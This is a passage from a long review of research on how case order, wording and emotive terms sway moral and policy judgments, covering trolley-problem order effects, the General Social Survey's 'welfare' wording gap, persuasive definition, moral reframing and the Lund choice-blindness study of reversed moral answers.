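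The order of Switch and Push explains only part of this difference. If the four combinations of orders had about equal numbers of philosophers, the percentages imply that reversing the luck cases changed endorsement by about 26 percentage points, compared with 16 for reversing Switch and Push. The luck cases have nothing to do with means and side effects, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that they would affect this principle. Perhaps drawing one moral distinction makes people more inclined to draw another.

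The order of the cases had mixed effects on whether people accepted other principles. After seeing the luck cases in one order, 29% of philosophers said that people who do the same thing with different results should receive different punishments, compared with 45% after the other order. The order made no difference to non-philosophers' answers. For the principle that actively killing is worse than allowing someone to die, order had no reliable effect on philosophers, but 44% of people without advanced degrees accepted the principle after one order and 52% after the other.

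### The follow-up in 2015

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the order effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, published in 2015, they surveyed 497 philosophers and 921 academics in other fields, all with graduate degrees. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each case and were told to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. These participants took about twice as long as the others.

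The delay did not reduce the effect of order on their judgments of the cases. Overall, 24% of participants rated Switch and Push alike when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as other academics. Philosophers' choices in the disease problem also depended on whether the options mentioned people saved or people dying.

The result for the principle was different. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the cases in the other order, a small and statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The confidence interval allowed for a shift of at most 6 points in the predicted direction, well below the 16 points of the earlier study. Among other academics, the difference was again opposite to the prediction, at 51% and 58%, and Schwitzgebel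 and Cushman have no explanation for this.

Unlike the old questionnaire, the new one left out the luck cases, put the disease problems between the boxcars and the principle, and made half the participants reflect. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle whether the 2012 result holds. That result may depend on the details of the original questionnaire or may have been largely chance. The effect of order on judgments about cases is well supported, but its effect on philosophers' acceptance of the doctrine is not, and the 70% and 28% figures are misleading without the follow-up results.

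There was better evidence that the choice of case mattered. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop, in which pulling a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the boxcar's path. The doctrine treats Push and Drop alike, since both involve using a person as a means, but 60% of the non-philosophers who had read Push endorsed the doctrine, against 50% of those who had read Drop. Push seems much worse than Switch partly because of the physical contact, and some people probably took the doctrine to explain the whole difference. The philosophers showed a similar but smaller gap, which was not statistically significant. Their answers did differ on another principle, about whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them impersonally. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said face to face was better, against 22% of those who had read Push.

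Rini suggests in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that views of even such a familiar doctrine might shift because some philosophers have no settled view of it. These philosophers know they are unsettled, but they could not say so on the 2012 questionnaire. In a separate survey that allowed answers such as "leaning toward", fewer than half of the philosophers gave a plain answer to the trolley problem. Rini distinguishes such passing reactions from *considered judgments*, which people hold confidently and over time, and on which philosophers hope to build their theories. She also notes that only a minority of philosophers seem to have shifted.

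In the follow-up, 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine, but the order of the cases affected their judgments of those cases as much as anyone else's. This counts against Rini's explanation as it applies to the cases, though people may overestimate how stable their opinions are. As a better test, she suggests questioning the same philosophers at two different times, recording how confident they are and letting them answer "not sure".

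### A principle beside a hard case

In these experiments, everyone read both cases of a pair before the principle. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) instead showed only some people a difficult case. The principle was that anyone facing a life-or-death choice should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this when they read it on its own.

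The difficult case was Transplant, in which a doctor could save five dying patients by killing one person and using that person's organs. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong. Online participants judged a series of stories, the last of which was either Transplant or a story with no moral content. They then marked their agreement with the principle on an unnumbered slider, which made it hard to remember and repeat an earlier answer.

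People who had read Transplant agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately afterwards and by 0.59 about six hours later. Only 67 of the 195 participants came back for the second session, but their first ratings had not differed reliably from those of the people who dropped out.

A second experiment found the same thing, and included groups who first saw the principle in the later session. If you picked one person at random from each of those groups, the one who had not read Transplant would have a 67% chance of rating the principle higher, where 50% would mean no difference. Horne and colleagues take this as evidence that people revised their beliefs when they read the dilemma, without being asked. A desire to look consistent is a less likely explanation after six hours and several unrelated stories.

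Nobody rated the principle before reading Transplant, so the experiments compared different people rather than tracking whether anyone changed their mind. The case may also have changed what people took the principle to mean, in which case the two groups were partly rating different principles. Someone who hadn't read Transplant might take "whatever means necessary" to mean breaking down a door or breaking a speed limit, while someone who had just read it might think of killing a person for their organs. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have read the principle in the weaker way, though they think most would have had killing in mind.

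A presenter can lower acceptance of a principle without changing its wording, by choosing which case people read first. Suppose Ruth reads the principle "If someone asks about something important in their own life, tell them the truth." She will probably accept it if she has just been thinking about a patient who asks for his diagnosis, but she may well reject it if she has just been thinking about a man with dementia who keeps asking for his dead wife.

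Showing Ruth the principle without examples doesn't avoid the problem, because she then has to supply her own, and the diagnosis is one she has already thought about. It would be more informative to ask her about the principle alone, show her the dementia case, and then ask again. If she still agrees, she has at least accepted the principle knowing one of its drawbacks.

### How much unreliability is too much?

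Moral intuitionists hold that we can be justified in some moral judgments without inferring them from anything else. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects undermine this view. If a person would call an act wrong under one description and permissible under another, and the descriptions don't differ in any way that matters morally, one of those judgments must be mistaken. A process that often produces such pairs is unreliable, so we need independent support before trusting its results. With that support, moral judgments can still be justified.

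Demaree-Cotton accepts that an unreliable process can't justify a belief by itself, but denies that these experiments show enough unreliability. She subtracts one group's percentage from the other's. When 62% of philosophers endorse the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other, she infers that 16% would have answered differently in the other group and 84% would not. Averaging the significant effects in the studies she reviewed, she finds that about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of being wrong. She also expects everyday judgments to be steadier, since most of the experiments used strange and difficult dilemmas.

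But the subtraction gives only a minimum. Some philosophers might endorse the doctrine only after seeing Switch first, and others only after seeing Push first, and these changes would partly cancel out in the totals. The published percentages are compatible with anything from 16% to 92% of philosophers changing their answers. The top of that range is absurd, but the true figure could easily be higher than 16%. On the other hand, a person whose answer depends on the frame is presumably right in one of the two frames. If 20% of judgments change, and people see each frame equally often, they are wrong because of the frame about 10% of the time.

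McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, also criticize the 80% figure in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021). They combined 146 experiments, involving 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive wording, such as lives saved, with negative wording, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave each wording to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for small studies with weak results that probably went unpublished.

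If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that a random person from one group would have about a 64% chance of scoring higher than a random person from the other. At 0.22, the chance is about 56%, which is a real but modest effect. About 85% of the results came from the disease problem or modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton had left that problem out because it asks people to choose a program rather than say what is morally right. None of this is evidence about the order of cases or whether people accept general principles.

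Still, McDonald and colleagues think the results favor Sinnott-Armstrong's side. They argue that how much unreliability we should tolerate depends on what is at stake, so even a small effect could matter if a mistaken judgment would break up a family. This is a reasonable point, but it makes the dispute partly moral, so a better estimate of the effect can't settle it.

The most useful new evidence would come from giving the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing and concluded that their results strengthened the case against some moral judgments. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing can change how strongly people hold their verdicts even if the verdicts themselves are fairly stable, and that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy.

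Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that the argument from order, on one reading, would also discredit deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, since order affects all of these. Some order effects are also harmless. A juror who hears an alibi before the accusation may reasonably listen to the accusation differently. It is harder to defend a lasting difference in judgment between two people who have read Switch and Push in different orders but know the same facts about each.

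### Proper method or rationalization?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman thought many philosophers had rationalized, choosing a principle afterwards to justify judgments that the order of the cases had influenced. When Schwitzgebel described the 2012 results online, the commenter Jeremy Pierce objected that he was trying "to turn the proper method of doing ethical theory into a fallacy". Philosophers are supposed to find principles that fit their judgments about cases. If a philosopher thinks pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch, and the doctrine explains why, she has some reason to accept the doctrine.

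The view that one may decide about the cases first and the doctrine second is a respectable one in ethics. As Lerner et al. (2013) explain, a philosopher whose principle conflicts with her judgment about a case has to give up one of them. Particularists about moral knowledge favor the judgment, and generalists favor the principle. A particularist would see nothing wrong with starting from the cases, and would say that the people who read Transplant were right to think less of the utilitarian principle.

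Schwitzgebel replied that a rationalized principle might still be true, but he objected that it rested on something the philosophers themselves would not have accepted as a reason. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) define rationalization similarly, as occurring when something with little bearing on whether a conclusion is justified leads a person to favor it and then biases their search for justifications.

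Pierce's objection succeeds against anyone who thinks it is suspicious merely to choose a principle after judging the cases. It doesn't defend a principle that fits judgments the person would not have made if the cases had come in another order. It also can't easily explain why the luck cases seemed to affect whether people accepted the doctrine of double effect, since a principle about means and side effects doesn't explain a judgment about drunk drivers. That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, and the follow-up did not include the luck cases.

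A model that extracts principles from people's answers to cases has the same problem, even if nobody rationalizes. People who see Switch first are more likely to distinguish it from Push, and a model could reasonably infer the doctrine from their answers. People who see Push first are more likely to condemn both, and a model might infer that it is wrong to kill one person to save others, whether as a means or as a side effect. Each group might sincerely accept the principle it was shown. Randomizing the order would stop a presenter from favoring one principle across a large group, but each person would still judge the cases in only one order. The presenter would have to ask Ruth again on another day, with the cases reversed, to find out whether her principle depends on the order.

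## Emotive words: "welfare" against "assistance to the poor"

Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the cases that people read before a principle, but not the wording of the principle itself. Survey researchers have more often changed only a word or two. Their best-known result comes from the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Since 1973 its interviewers have named a series of public problems and asked whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each. One of the items was "welfare", but in 1984 some people heard "assistance to the poor" instead, and they were more than twice as likely to say that the country was spending too little.

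Answers to questions about "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" come close to a view of what a country owes its poorer members, though neither phrase is a moral principle. A model that extracts principles from answers would probably produce a stingy one from the answers about "welfare" and a generous one from the answers about "assistance to the poor".

### Four decades of one experiment

The researchers used a *split ballot*, dividing the sample at random and giving each part a different version of the questions. Because the division was random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. In 1984, each third of the sample got a different version. Tom W. Smith reported in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* that 24.6% of people thought the country was spending too little on "welfare", 64.0% on "assistance to the poor" and 69.3% on "caring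 for the poor".

From 1985 the researchers kept only the first two wordings and gave each to half the sample. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) combined 15 surveys with about 29,300 people in all. The gap averaged 43.7 percentage points and stayed between 38 and 47 in every year. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) continued the series, counting only people who gave an opinion.

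| Year | "Welfare": too little | "Welfare": too much | "Assistance to the poor": too little | "Assistance to the poor": too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.4% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 11.3% |
| 1994 | 13.1% | 62.4% | 59.3% | 15.5% |
| 2000 | 20.8% | 39.3% | 64.3% | 11.5% |
| 2010 | 23.2% | 42.4% | 67.5% | 9.9% |
| 2018 | 23.6% | 38.9% | 73.2% | 7.2% |

The gap was 49.6 points in both 2016 and 2018, wider than in any earlier survey. Each person heard only one wording, but if the two halves of the 2018 sample held similar views, at least 12% of Americans (73.2 + 38.9 − 100) would have said both that the country spends too little on assistance to the poor and that it spends too much on welfare. In a different poll, AP-NORC's *Many Believe Poverty and Homelessness Are Increasing* (2025), 54% thought the government was spending too little to help people in need. That question used yet another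 wording, so the lower figure doesn't show that support has fallen.

Most rewordings have a much smaller effect. The researchers also tried a second phrase for each of the other ten items on the original list, and Smith found that five of these changes moved the share answering "too little" by less than 1.5 points on average. Answers were almost the same for "the military, armaments, and defense" and "national defense". The second-largest effect, 26.3 points, came from asking about "assistance to big cities" instead of "solving the problems of the big cities", but here the "assistance" wording got less support. So the word "assistance" does not make every kind of spending popular, and the gap in support between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" comes mainly from the word "welfare".

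### What people hear in "welfare"

One common explanation was that "welfare" was a code word for race, as the political scientist Gerald Wright had argued. Smith tested this by comparing people's answers on spending with their answers to 20 questions about racial matters. People with more tolerant attitudes wanted to spend more, but this was as true of "assistance to the poor" as of "welfare". On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average associations in 1984 were 0.24 and 0.23. If racial feeling explained the gap, it should predict the answers about welfare better. The result makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a racial image might lower support by about the same amount among tolerant and intolerant people.

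Smith preferred the explanation that the word "welfare" makes people think of waste, bureaucracy and cheats. People who opposed more spending on welfare tended to say that their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were, if anything, slightly less likely to say so. Smith found the link with taxes in four of six surveys, but it disappeared in 1985, and he had no questions about government waste to test the explanation directly.

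In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Rasinski thought that a new word more often changes what respondents think the question is about than persuades them. Survey researchers had usually treated a loaded word as a kind of persuasion, which should work best on people with little education or weak opinions. In 1986, 23.5% of people who had been to college wanted more spent on welfare and 57.3% wanted more spent on the poor. Among people who had only finished high school, the figures were 18.3% and 64.8%. The gap was smaller in the college group, but it was still 34 points. For the question about big cities in 1984, the gap was wider among college-educated people than among people who had not finished high school.

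This counts against the idea that wording effects are a weakness of the uneducated. It doesn't show what people had in mind when they heard "welfare". Rasinski had inferred that from their answers, and suggested that researchers ask people directly.

### Does "welfare" mean "assistance to the poor"?

If Rasinski is right, the two groups may have answered different questions, which is an objection to treating the experiment as evidence about emotive words. "Welfare" usually refers to particular government programs, above all cash payments, while "assistance to the poor" could include job training, school meals or housing. A person who thinks cash payments are a bad way to help can consistently want less welfare and more assistance. Smith cites a 1968 Gallup poll in which support depended on the kind of help proposed. In that poll, 31.9% of people endorsed welfare payments of up to $3,200 for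 a family of four, while 77.2% wanted the government to guarantee enough work for a wage earner to earn the same amount.

The trend over time also supports the objection. Congress reformed welfare in the mid-1990s, and the share of people who thought the country spent too much on it fell from 62.4% in 1994 to 39.3% in 2000. Smith and Son attribute part of the rise in support to the reforms. People were apparently responding to the programs and not only to the word "welfare".

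Yet Smith found that food stamps, which clearly help the poor, were no more popular than welfare. This suggests that many people like the aim of helping the poor but dislike the actual programs that pursue it. If so, the welfare gap is similar to the one that Prothro and Grigg found between support for democratic principles and support for their applications. "Assistance to the poor" is both more abstract and kinder than "welfare", and the General Social Survey can't separate the effects of these two differences.

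The phrases are therefore not an equivalence frame, and replacing one with the other in a rule can change the rule's verdicts. To find out how much of the gap would remain if the phrases meant the same thing, researchers could describe a fixed list of programs and their budgets to two groups, calling the list "welfare" for one group and "assistance to the poor" for the other. The result is hard to predict, but a gap of nearly 50 points is large enough to include both a real difference in meaning and a substantial emotional response to the words.

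### Emotive meaning and persuasive definition

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the best-known account of the feeling that a word carries. In a 1937 paper he distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, roughly the information it conveys about the world, from its *emotive meaning*, a tendency to express and arouse feelings that it has acquired through use. "Welfare" shows that a word can acquire a strong emotive meaning in a few decades without dictionaries recording it. Smith looked it up in nine dictionaries and found that none mentioned any negative connotation, and that none recognized its use for relief payments until the mid-1960s.

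Stevenson later distinguished feelings that depend on the description a word conveys from feelings that have become independent of it, which helps with the objection about meaning. If people dislike "welfare" because they believe the programs are wasteful, the dislike is dependent and should fade once they stop believing it. An independent dislike would persist whatever they learned about the programs. The change after the welfare reforms suggests that some of the dislike was dependent.

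In 1938 Charles Stevenson described a technique he called *persuasive definition*. Suppose people in a community admire those they call "cultured", meaning well read and knowledgeable about the arts. A critic who cares more about imagination tells them that *true* culture is imaginative sensitivity. The critic has changed the word's descriptive meaning but kept its emotive meaning, so if people accept the new definition, they will admire imaginative people instead.

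A presenter might show Ruth the principle "If someone asks about something important in their own life, it is wrong not to tell them." A second version might replace "not to tell them" with "to betray them." Ruth could easily doubt the first, but it is hard to imagine her rejecting the second. Calling an act a betrayal already counts it as wrong, so the second principle means little more than that a certain kind of wrong is wrong. It leaves open whether the carer betrays the man with dementia by gently saying that his wife is out.

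A presenter could settle that question with a persuasive definition, such as "Real betrayal is leaving people in ignorance about their own lives." If Ruth accepts this too, she is committed to telling the man each time that his wife is dead. She may have agreed while thinking of disloyal friends, and transferred her feelings about them to the carer without considering his case. The emotive sentence in the original example, "it is a betrayal to keep the truth from them", combines the rule and the definition, which makes the step even easier to miss. This danger exists whether or not Stevenson is right in his wider view that moral statements mainly serve to express and influence attitudes.

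### "Wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy"

Experiments on moral terms have mostly found small effects. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) presented 740 people online with 15 stories, including versions of Switch and Push, a drunk driver, a lie, and a consensual act of incest. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each person saw only one of the four words, and half saw it with "morally" in front.

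The average ratings were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest difference was about a third of a point on a nine-point scale, and the choice of adjective accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in the ratings. By comparison, people rated the boxcar cases 1.17 points more harshly when the side-track case came last than when it came first. The adjective made no detectable difference to ratings of the stories about deceit, which are the closest to Ruth's. It mattered more for disgusting behavior, such as eating sloppily in private, where "inappropriate" averaged 4.10 and "forbidden" 3.41. No change of adjective moved the average for any type of story across the scale's midpoint.

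This is reassuring for psychologists who want to compare studies that use different terms. It is also a little surprising, because the four words have different meanings. Someone can do wrong without deserving blame, for instance through an honest mistake, and a practice can be inappropriate without being forbidden. Perhaps people treated all four as ways of asking how bad the act was.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, gave 660 participants three versions of a dilemma in which someone could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a greater one. In one version the act was legal, in another it carried four years in jail, and the third did not mention the law. For every version, participants judged whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the person *should* do it, and whether it was the *best action*. They judged the act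 more harshly when asked about "should" and "best action" than when asked about the other terms. The law affected all six judgments, but its effect on "impermissible" was nearly twice as large as on any other term. That makes sense, since people also use "permitted" for what the law allows.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that words such as "best action" draw attention to the calculation behind the act, and that people condemn it more harshly to avoid seeming cold. A simpler explanation is that denying that someone should do a thing is weaker than calling it wrong, but the scale counted both as condemnation. I may think that a stranger is free to give me a kidney without thinking that he should. This can't fully explain the result, because in an earlier study that Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite, more people said that a trolley should be diverted than said that diverting it was permissible.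 Their result about "impermissible" is also uncertain, because it did not hold when they analyzed the data by dilemma instead of by participant.

Larger differences appear with "forbid" and "allow". In a comparison that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. A government that does not allow a speech has forbidden it, so the two answers ought to match. According to O'Hara and colleagues, a later review of such experiments by Bregje Holleman confirmed that people are reluctant to forbid things but quite ready to "not allow" them. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed that people without a strong opinion say no to both questions, because forbidding and allowing each sound like taking a stand. Some people might therefore accept a principle that begins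 "Do not allow" but not one that begins "Forbid". Prothro and Grigg asked voters whether they agreed that a Communist or a Black person should not be "allowed" to run for mayor. Fewer voters might have agreed that the town should forbid it.

Alexander Walker and colleagues came closest to testing whether such effects survive once people know the facts. In experiments on euphemism published in 2021, with 1,906 Americans in total, they described the same acts in agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". People judged the acts more favorably under the agreeable terms. When the researchers added a detailed description of what the person had done, the effect shrank but did not disappear. People also regarded both kinds of description as largely truthful, and they trusted speakers who used either kind more than they trusted liars. Speakers can therefore slant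 a description with little damage to their reputations.

The shrinking effect may help explain why "welfare" changes people's answers so much and "blameworthy" so little. O'Hara and colleagues' participants had read a story and could judge the act for themselves, while people who heard "welfare" had only the word. Like the survey question, an abstract principle comes without a case to judge, so an emotive word in it may have more influence than the experiments with stories suggest. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

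### Arguing in the audience's own moral terms

The same emotive word affects some people more than others. *Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in the moral vocabulary of people who usually oppose it, for example by telling American conservatives that protecting the environment is patriotic. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) describes the theory behind it, moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several basic concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and less to the other three.

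Much of the evidence is favorable. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2013 that a message about pollution and purity brought conservatives' environmental attitudes level with those of liberals. In a later field experiment, canvassers increased support for abortion rights through conversations fitted to each person's stated values. But several other studies found no effect or only a partial one. In one, messages worked when they appealed to traditionally conservative values but not liberal ones. Feinberg and Willer suggest that some of the messages failed because they were badly constructed and did not arouse the right emotions. They may be right, but this explanation would be more convincing if researchers could identify well-constructed messages before an experiment, since otherwise they can explain away any failure.

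Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked whether people would be willing to use the technique. They had 249 American liberals choose a message about the environment for an imaginary conservative audience, and 73% chose the one in conservative terms, mostly because they expected it to work. Participants still felt that the liberal message was truer to their own values. Someone who presents a principle in a listener's moral terms therefore may not share the values behind them.

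Moral wording can also change how firmly people hold a view. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (2022), Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues ran three experiments in which more than 4,700 Americans read arguments against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Some arguments were about harm, unfairness or lost liberty, and others were about cost and inefficiency. Both kinds reduced support by similar amounts. But the moral arguments made people more likely to say their opinion rested on their core moral beliefs, by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while the practical arguments made them slightly less likely to say so.

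In the third experiment, people also played a game for money in which they could compromise on a policy with someone who disagreed. Those who had read the moral argument conceded less than those who had read a neutral description (0.16 standard deviations). The effects on compromise were small, and some of the other measures showed none. Even so, two people who accept the same conclusion may differ in how willing they are to revise it, and a record of whether they accept it won't show this.

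A recent experiment in Catalonia shows how hard it can be to predict which moral language will work. For *From Self-Interest to Collective Good* (2026), Tormos and Nastina surveyed 2,023 people about free riding, which includes cheating on taxes, dodging fares and claiming benefits without being entitled to them. A quarter read a short text about social order, with the example that roads are safe because drivers follow the rules. Another quarter read about the selfless volunteers at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics, and another about entrepreneurs who succeeded by setting aside some of society's limits. The rest were given no text.

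The text about social order clearly affected answers to one question, which asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (limit the influence of the collective in favor of individual freedom) to 10 (limit individual benefit in favor of the collective). The average was 4.58 without a text and 1.07 points higher after the text about order. The text about volunteers raised the average by 0.28 points and the one about entrepreneurs by 0.11, but neither increase was statistically significant. The social-order text had a larger effect on people on the political right.

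The three texts had almost the same effect on attitudes to free riding itself. People who read no text rated its justifiability at 2.39 out of 10. The text about order lowered this by 0.29 points, the one about volunteers by 0.27 and the one about entrepreneurs by 0.25. Tormos and Nastina had expected the text about entrepreneurs to make free riding seem more acceptable, and suggest that it may have provoked a reaction. But the three reductions are so similar that the moral content may have had little to do with them. All three texts included the phrase "great things can be achieved", and a neutral text of the same length would have been a better comparison than no text. The appeal to autonomy did not have the effect its designers intended, but these results don't show that the appeal to order worked much better against free riding.

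### When it is reasonable to respond to a word

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in a 2006 paper that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can itself "leak" information. They were disagreeing with the many psychologists who treat any response to such framing as a mistake. In one of their experiments, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, and were then asked to set out either "the half-full cup" or "the half-empty cup". People asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started out full. Both cups fitted either description, but the listeners sensibly guessed which one the speaker had in mind.

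The same reasoning applies to moral words. If a nurse with years of experience in dementia care tells Ruth that keeping the truth from a patient would be a betrayal, the word "betrayal" is some evidence that the nurse has seen patients feel betrayed, and Ruth can reasonably give it weight. The inference is much weaker when the wording comes from a procedure like Inverse Constitutional AI, where "betray" might be in the principle only because of a random draw. In that case, Ruth would be mistaking an accident for a considered judgment if she gave the word the same weight, and she couldn't tell from the sentence.

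In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under different descriptions, even knowingly. His main example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Under standard decision theory, this is irrational, because the value of an outcome shouldn't depend on how it is described. Bermúdez replies that each description brings out something that matters, and that a person who sees only one of them understands the situation less well.

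Ruth might be in a similar position. She could prefer sparing the man grief to telling him the truth, and prefer telling him the truth to deceiving him, while knowing that the only way to spare him is to deceive him. If Bermúdez is right, this isn't confusion, and not every framing effect is a sign of the unreliability that worries Sinnott-Armstrong. But this doesn't tell her what the carer should do. To decide that, she needs a way of weighing the grief against the deception that doesn't just depend on which description she heard last.

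The defense also applies only to someone who has both descriptions in mind, as Agamemnon does. Most framing experiments don't meet this condition. Respondents to the General Social Survey heard either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and nobody asked them to compare the two. A presenter who wanted Ruth's considered view could show her the principle with "betray" and again with "not tell", ask whether she thinks the two versions mean the same thing, and let her explain any difference in her answers.

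## Principles presented as the person's own answers: the Lund survey

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) of Lund University in Sweden tested whether people notice when someone misreports their moral opinions to them. The researchers asked people for their opinions, secretly reversed some of the answers, and then asked the same people to explain them.

*Choice blindness* is people's failure to notice that an answer presented as their own differs from the one they gave. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues first reported it in 2005, after asking people to choose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps. Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking, so the team wanted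 to know whether moral opinions would be harder to swap.

### The clipboard

The researchers recruited 160 people, aged 17 to 69, who were walking through a park. Each person filled in a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard, rating 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One group of 81 people rated general moral principles, and the other 79 rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

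A slip of paper lightly glued to the first page carried some of the statements. When the person folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, uncovering a reversed version of each statement. One principle on the slip was "What is morally permissible ought to be similar between different societies and cultures." In the version underneath, "vary" replaced "be similar." The ratings stayed on the page, so a person who had rejected the first sentence with a 2 now appeared to have rejected the second.

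The experimenter then asked the person to turn back to the first page, read three statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the three statements had been reversed. The experimenter summed up each answer, beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that", to make clear what the rating implied.

Hall and colleagues counted an altered answer as corrected if the person objected on the spot or said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. The debriefing gave people several chances to say so, the last after the researchers had revealed the trick. The researchers excluded neutral ratings of 5, which mean the same after a reversal.

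| Statements | Corrected on the spot | Reported afterwards | Corrected in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Both | 41.3% | 4.4% | 47.2% |

The 4.4% is probably a misprint, since the other figures imply about 6%. Participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversed answers, and 69% accepted at least one. Those who noticed a problem usually said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

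Hall and colleagues had expected abstract principles to be easier to reverse than concrete current issues, but the difference was small. It seems to have come from politically active people, who corrected more reversals on the spot when they had rated issues than when they had rated principles. Once the researchers accounted for this, participants corrected reversals on the spot no more often for issues than for principles.

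People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching the reversals. People were better at catching reversals of statements they had rated strongly, but they still missed 31.4% of them when their original answer was 1 or 9. It isn't clear why strong ratings helped, because reversing them also produced a bigger change. A 9 became a 1, while a 6 became only a 4, so people may have noticed the bigger change without caring more about the issue.

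### Arguing for the other side

Participants had to defend the reversed answers they accepted, not merely agree to them. Three raters, who did not know which answers had been altered, read transcripts of the explanations and estimated how far each speaker agreed with the statement. For accepted reversals, the raters' estimates followed the altered position closely, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for unaltered answers was 0.59. Counting only cases on which all three raters agreed, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

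Hall and colleagues think *self-attribution* plays a role here, meaning that people infer what they believe from what they seem to have said. The idea comes from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who proposed that we often learn our own attitudes much as we learn other people's, by observing behavior. A woman who sees that she has marked 8 beside a statement concludes that she agrees with it, and then looks for reasons to agree.

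Members of the team added, in a Scientific American article about a later experiment, that people defend themselves against criticism from others but have no such motive when they believe a view is their own, so they are free to consider its merits. If that is right, a presenter might get Ruth to accept a principle more easily by calling it hers than by arguing for it.

### The missing comparison

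The researchers presented the reversed statements to every participant as the participant's own answers. To measure the effect of attribution, they would also have needed to show some people the reversed statements as new ones, with no rating attached, and ask for their opinion. Some would have agreed because they had misread the original or both versions sounded reasonable. Only acceptance above that level would be evidence that attribution had an effect.

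Some of the reversals were also not true opposites. Someone could consistently reject both the claim that morality "ought to be similar" across cultures and the claim that it "ought to vary", if they thought neither was required. But the claim that an action which might harm the innocent can still be permissible did contradict its reversal, that such an action cannot be permissible. Hall and colleagues found no differences in correction between the individual statements, so the imperfect reversals probably don't explain much of the result.

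Politeness is a more serious alternative explanation. When Charles Foster discussed the experiment on an Oxford ethics blog, one reader objected that people crossing a park don't want to consider abstract questions, so they cooperate instead of thinking. Foster replied that this hardly explained how strenuously the participants had argued. The reader answered that anyone can find strenuous arguments for any position, if only to hide a lack of thought.

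Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy. They told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and ticking the wrong box is a common mistake. Participants also read each statement aloud and heard the experimenter restate it, so they are unlikely to have misread it at that stage. The researchers thought the debriefing would, if anything, exaggerate how many people had noticed, because claiming to have noticed is less embarrassing than admitting to having argued against one's own view. But people who had noticed and kept quiet would have had to admit to inventing reasons, which is also embarrassing.

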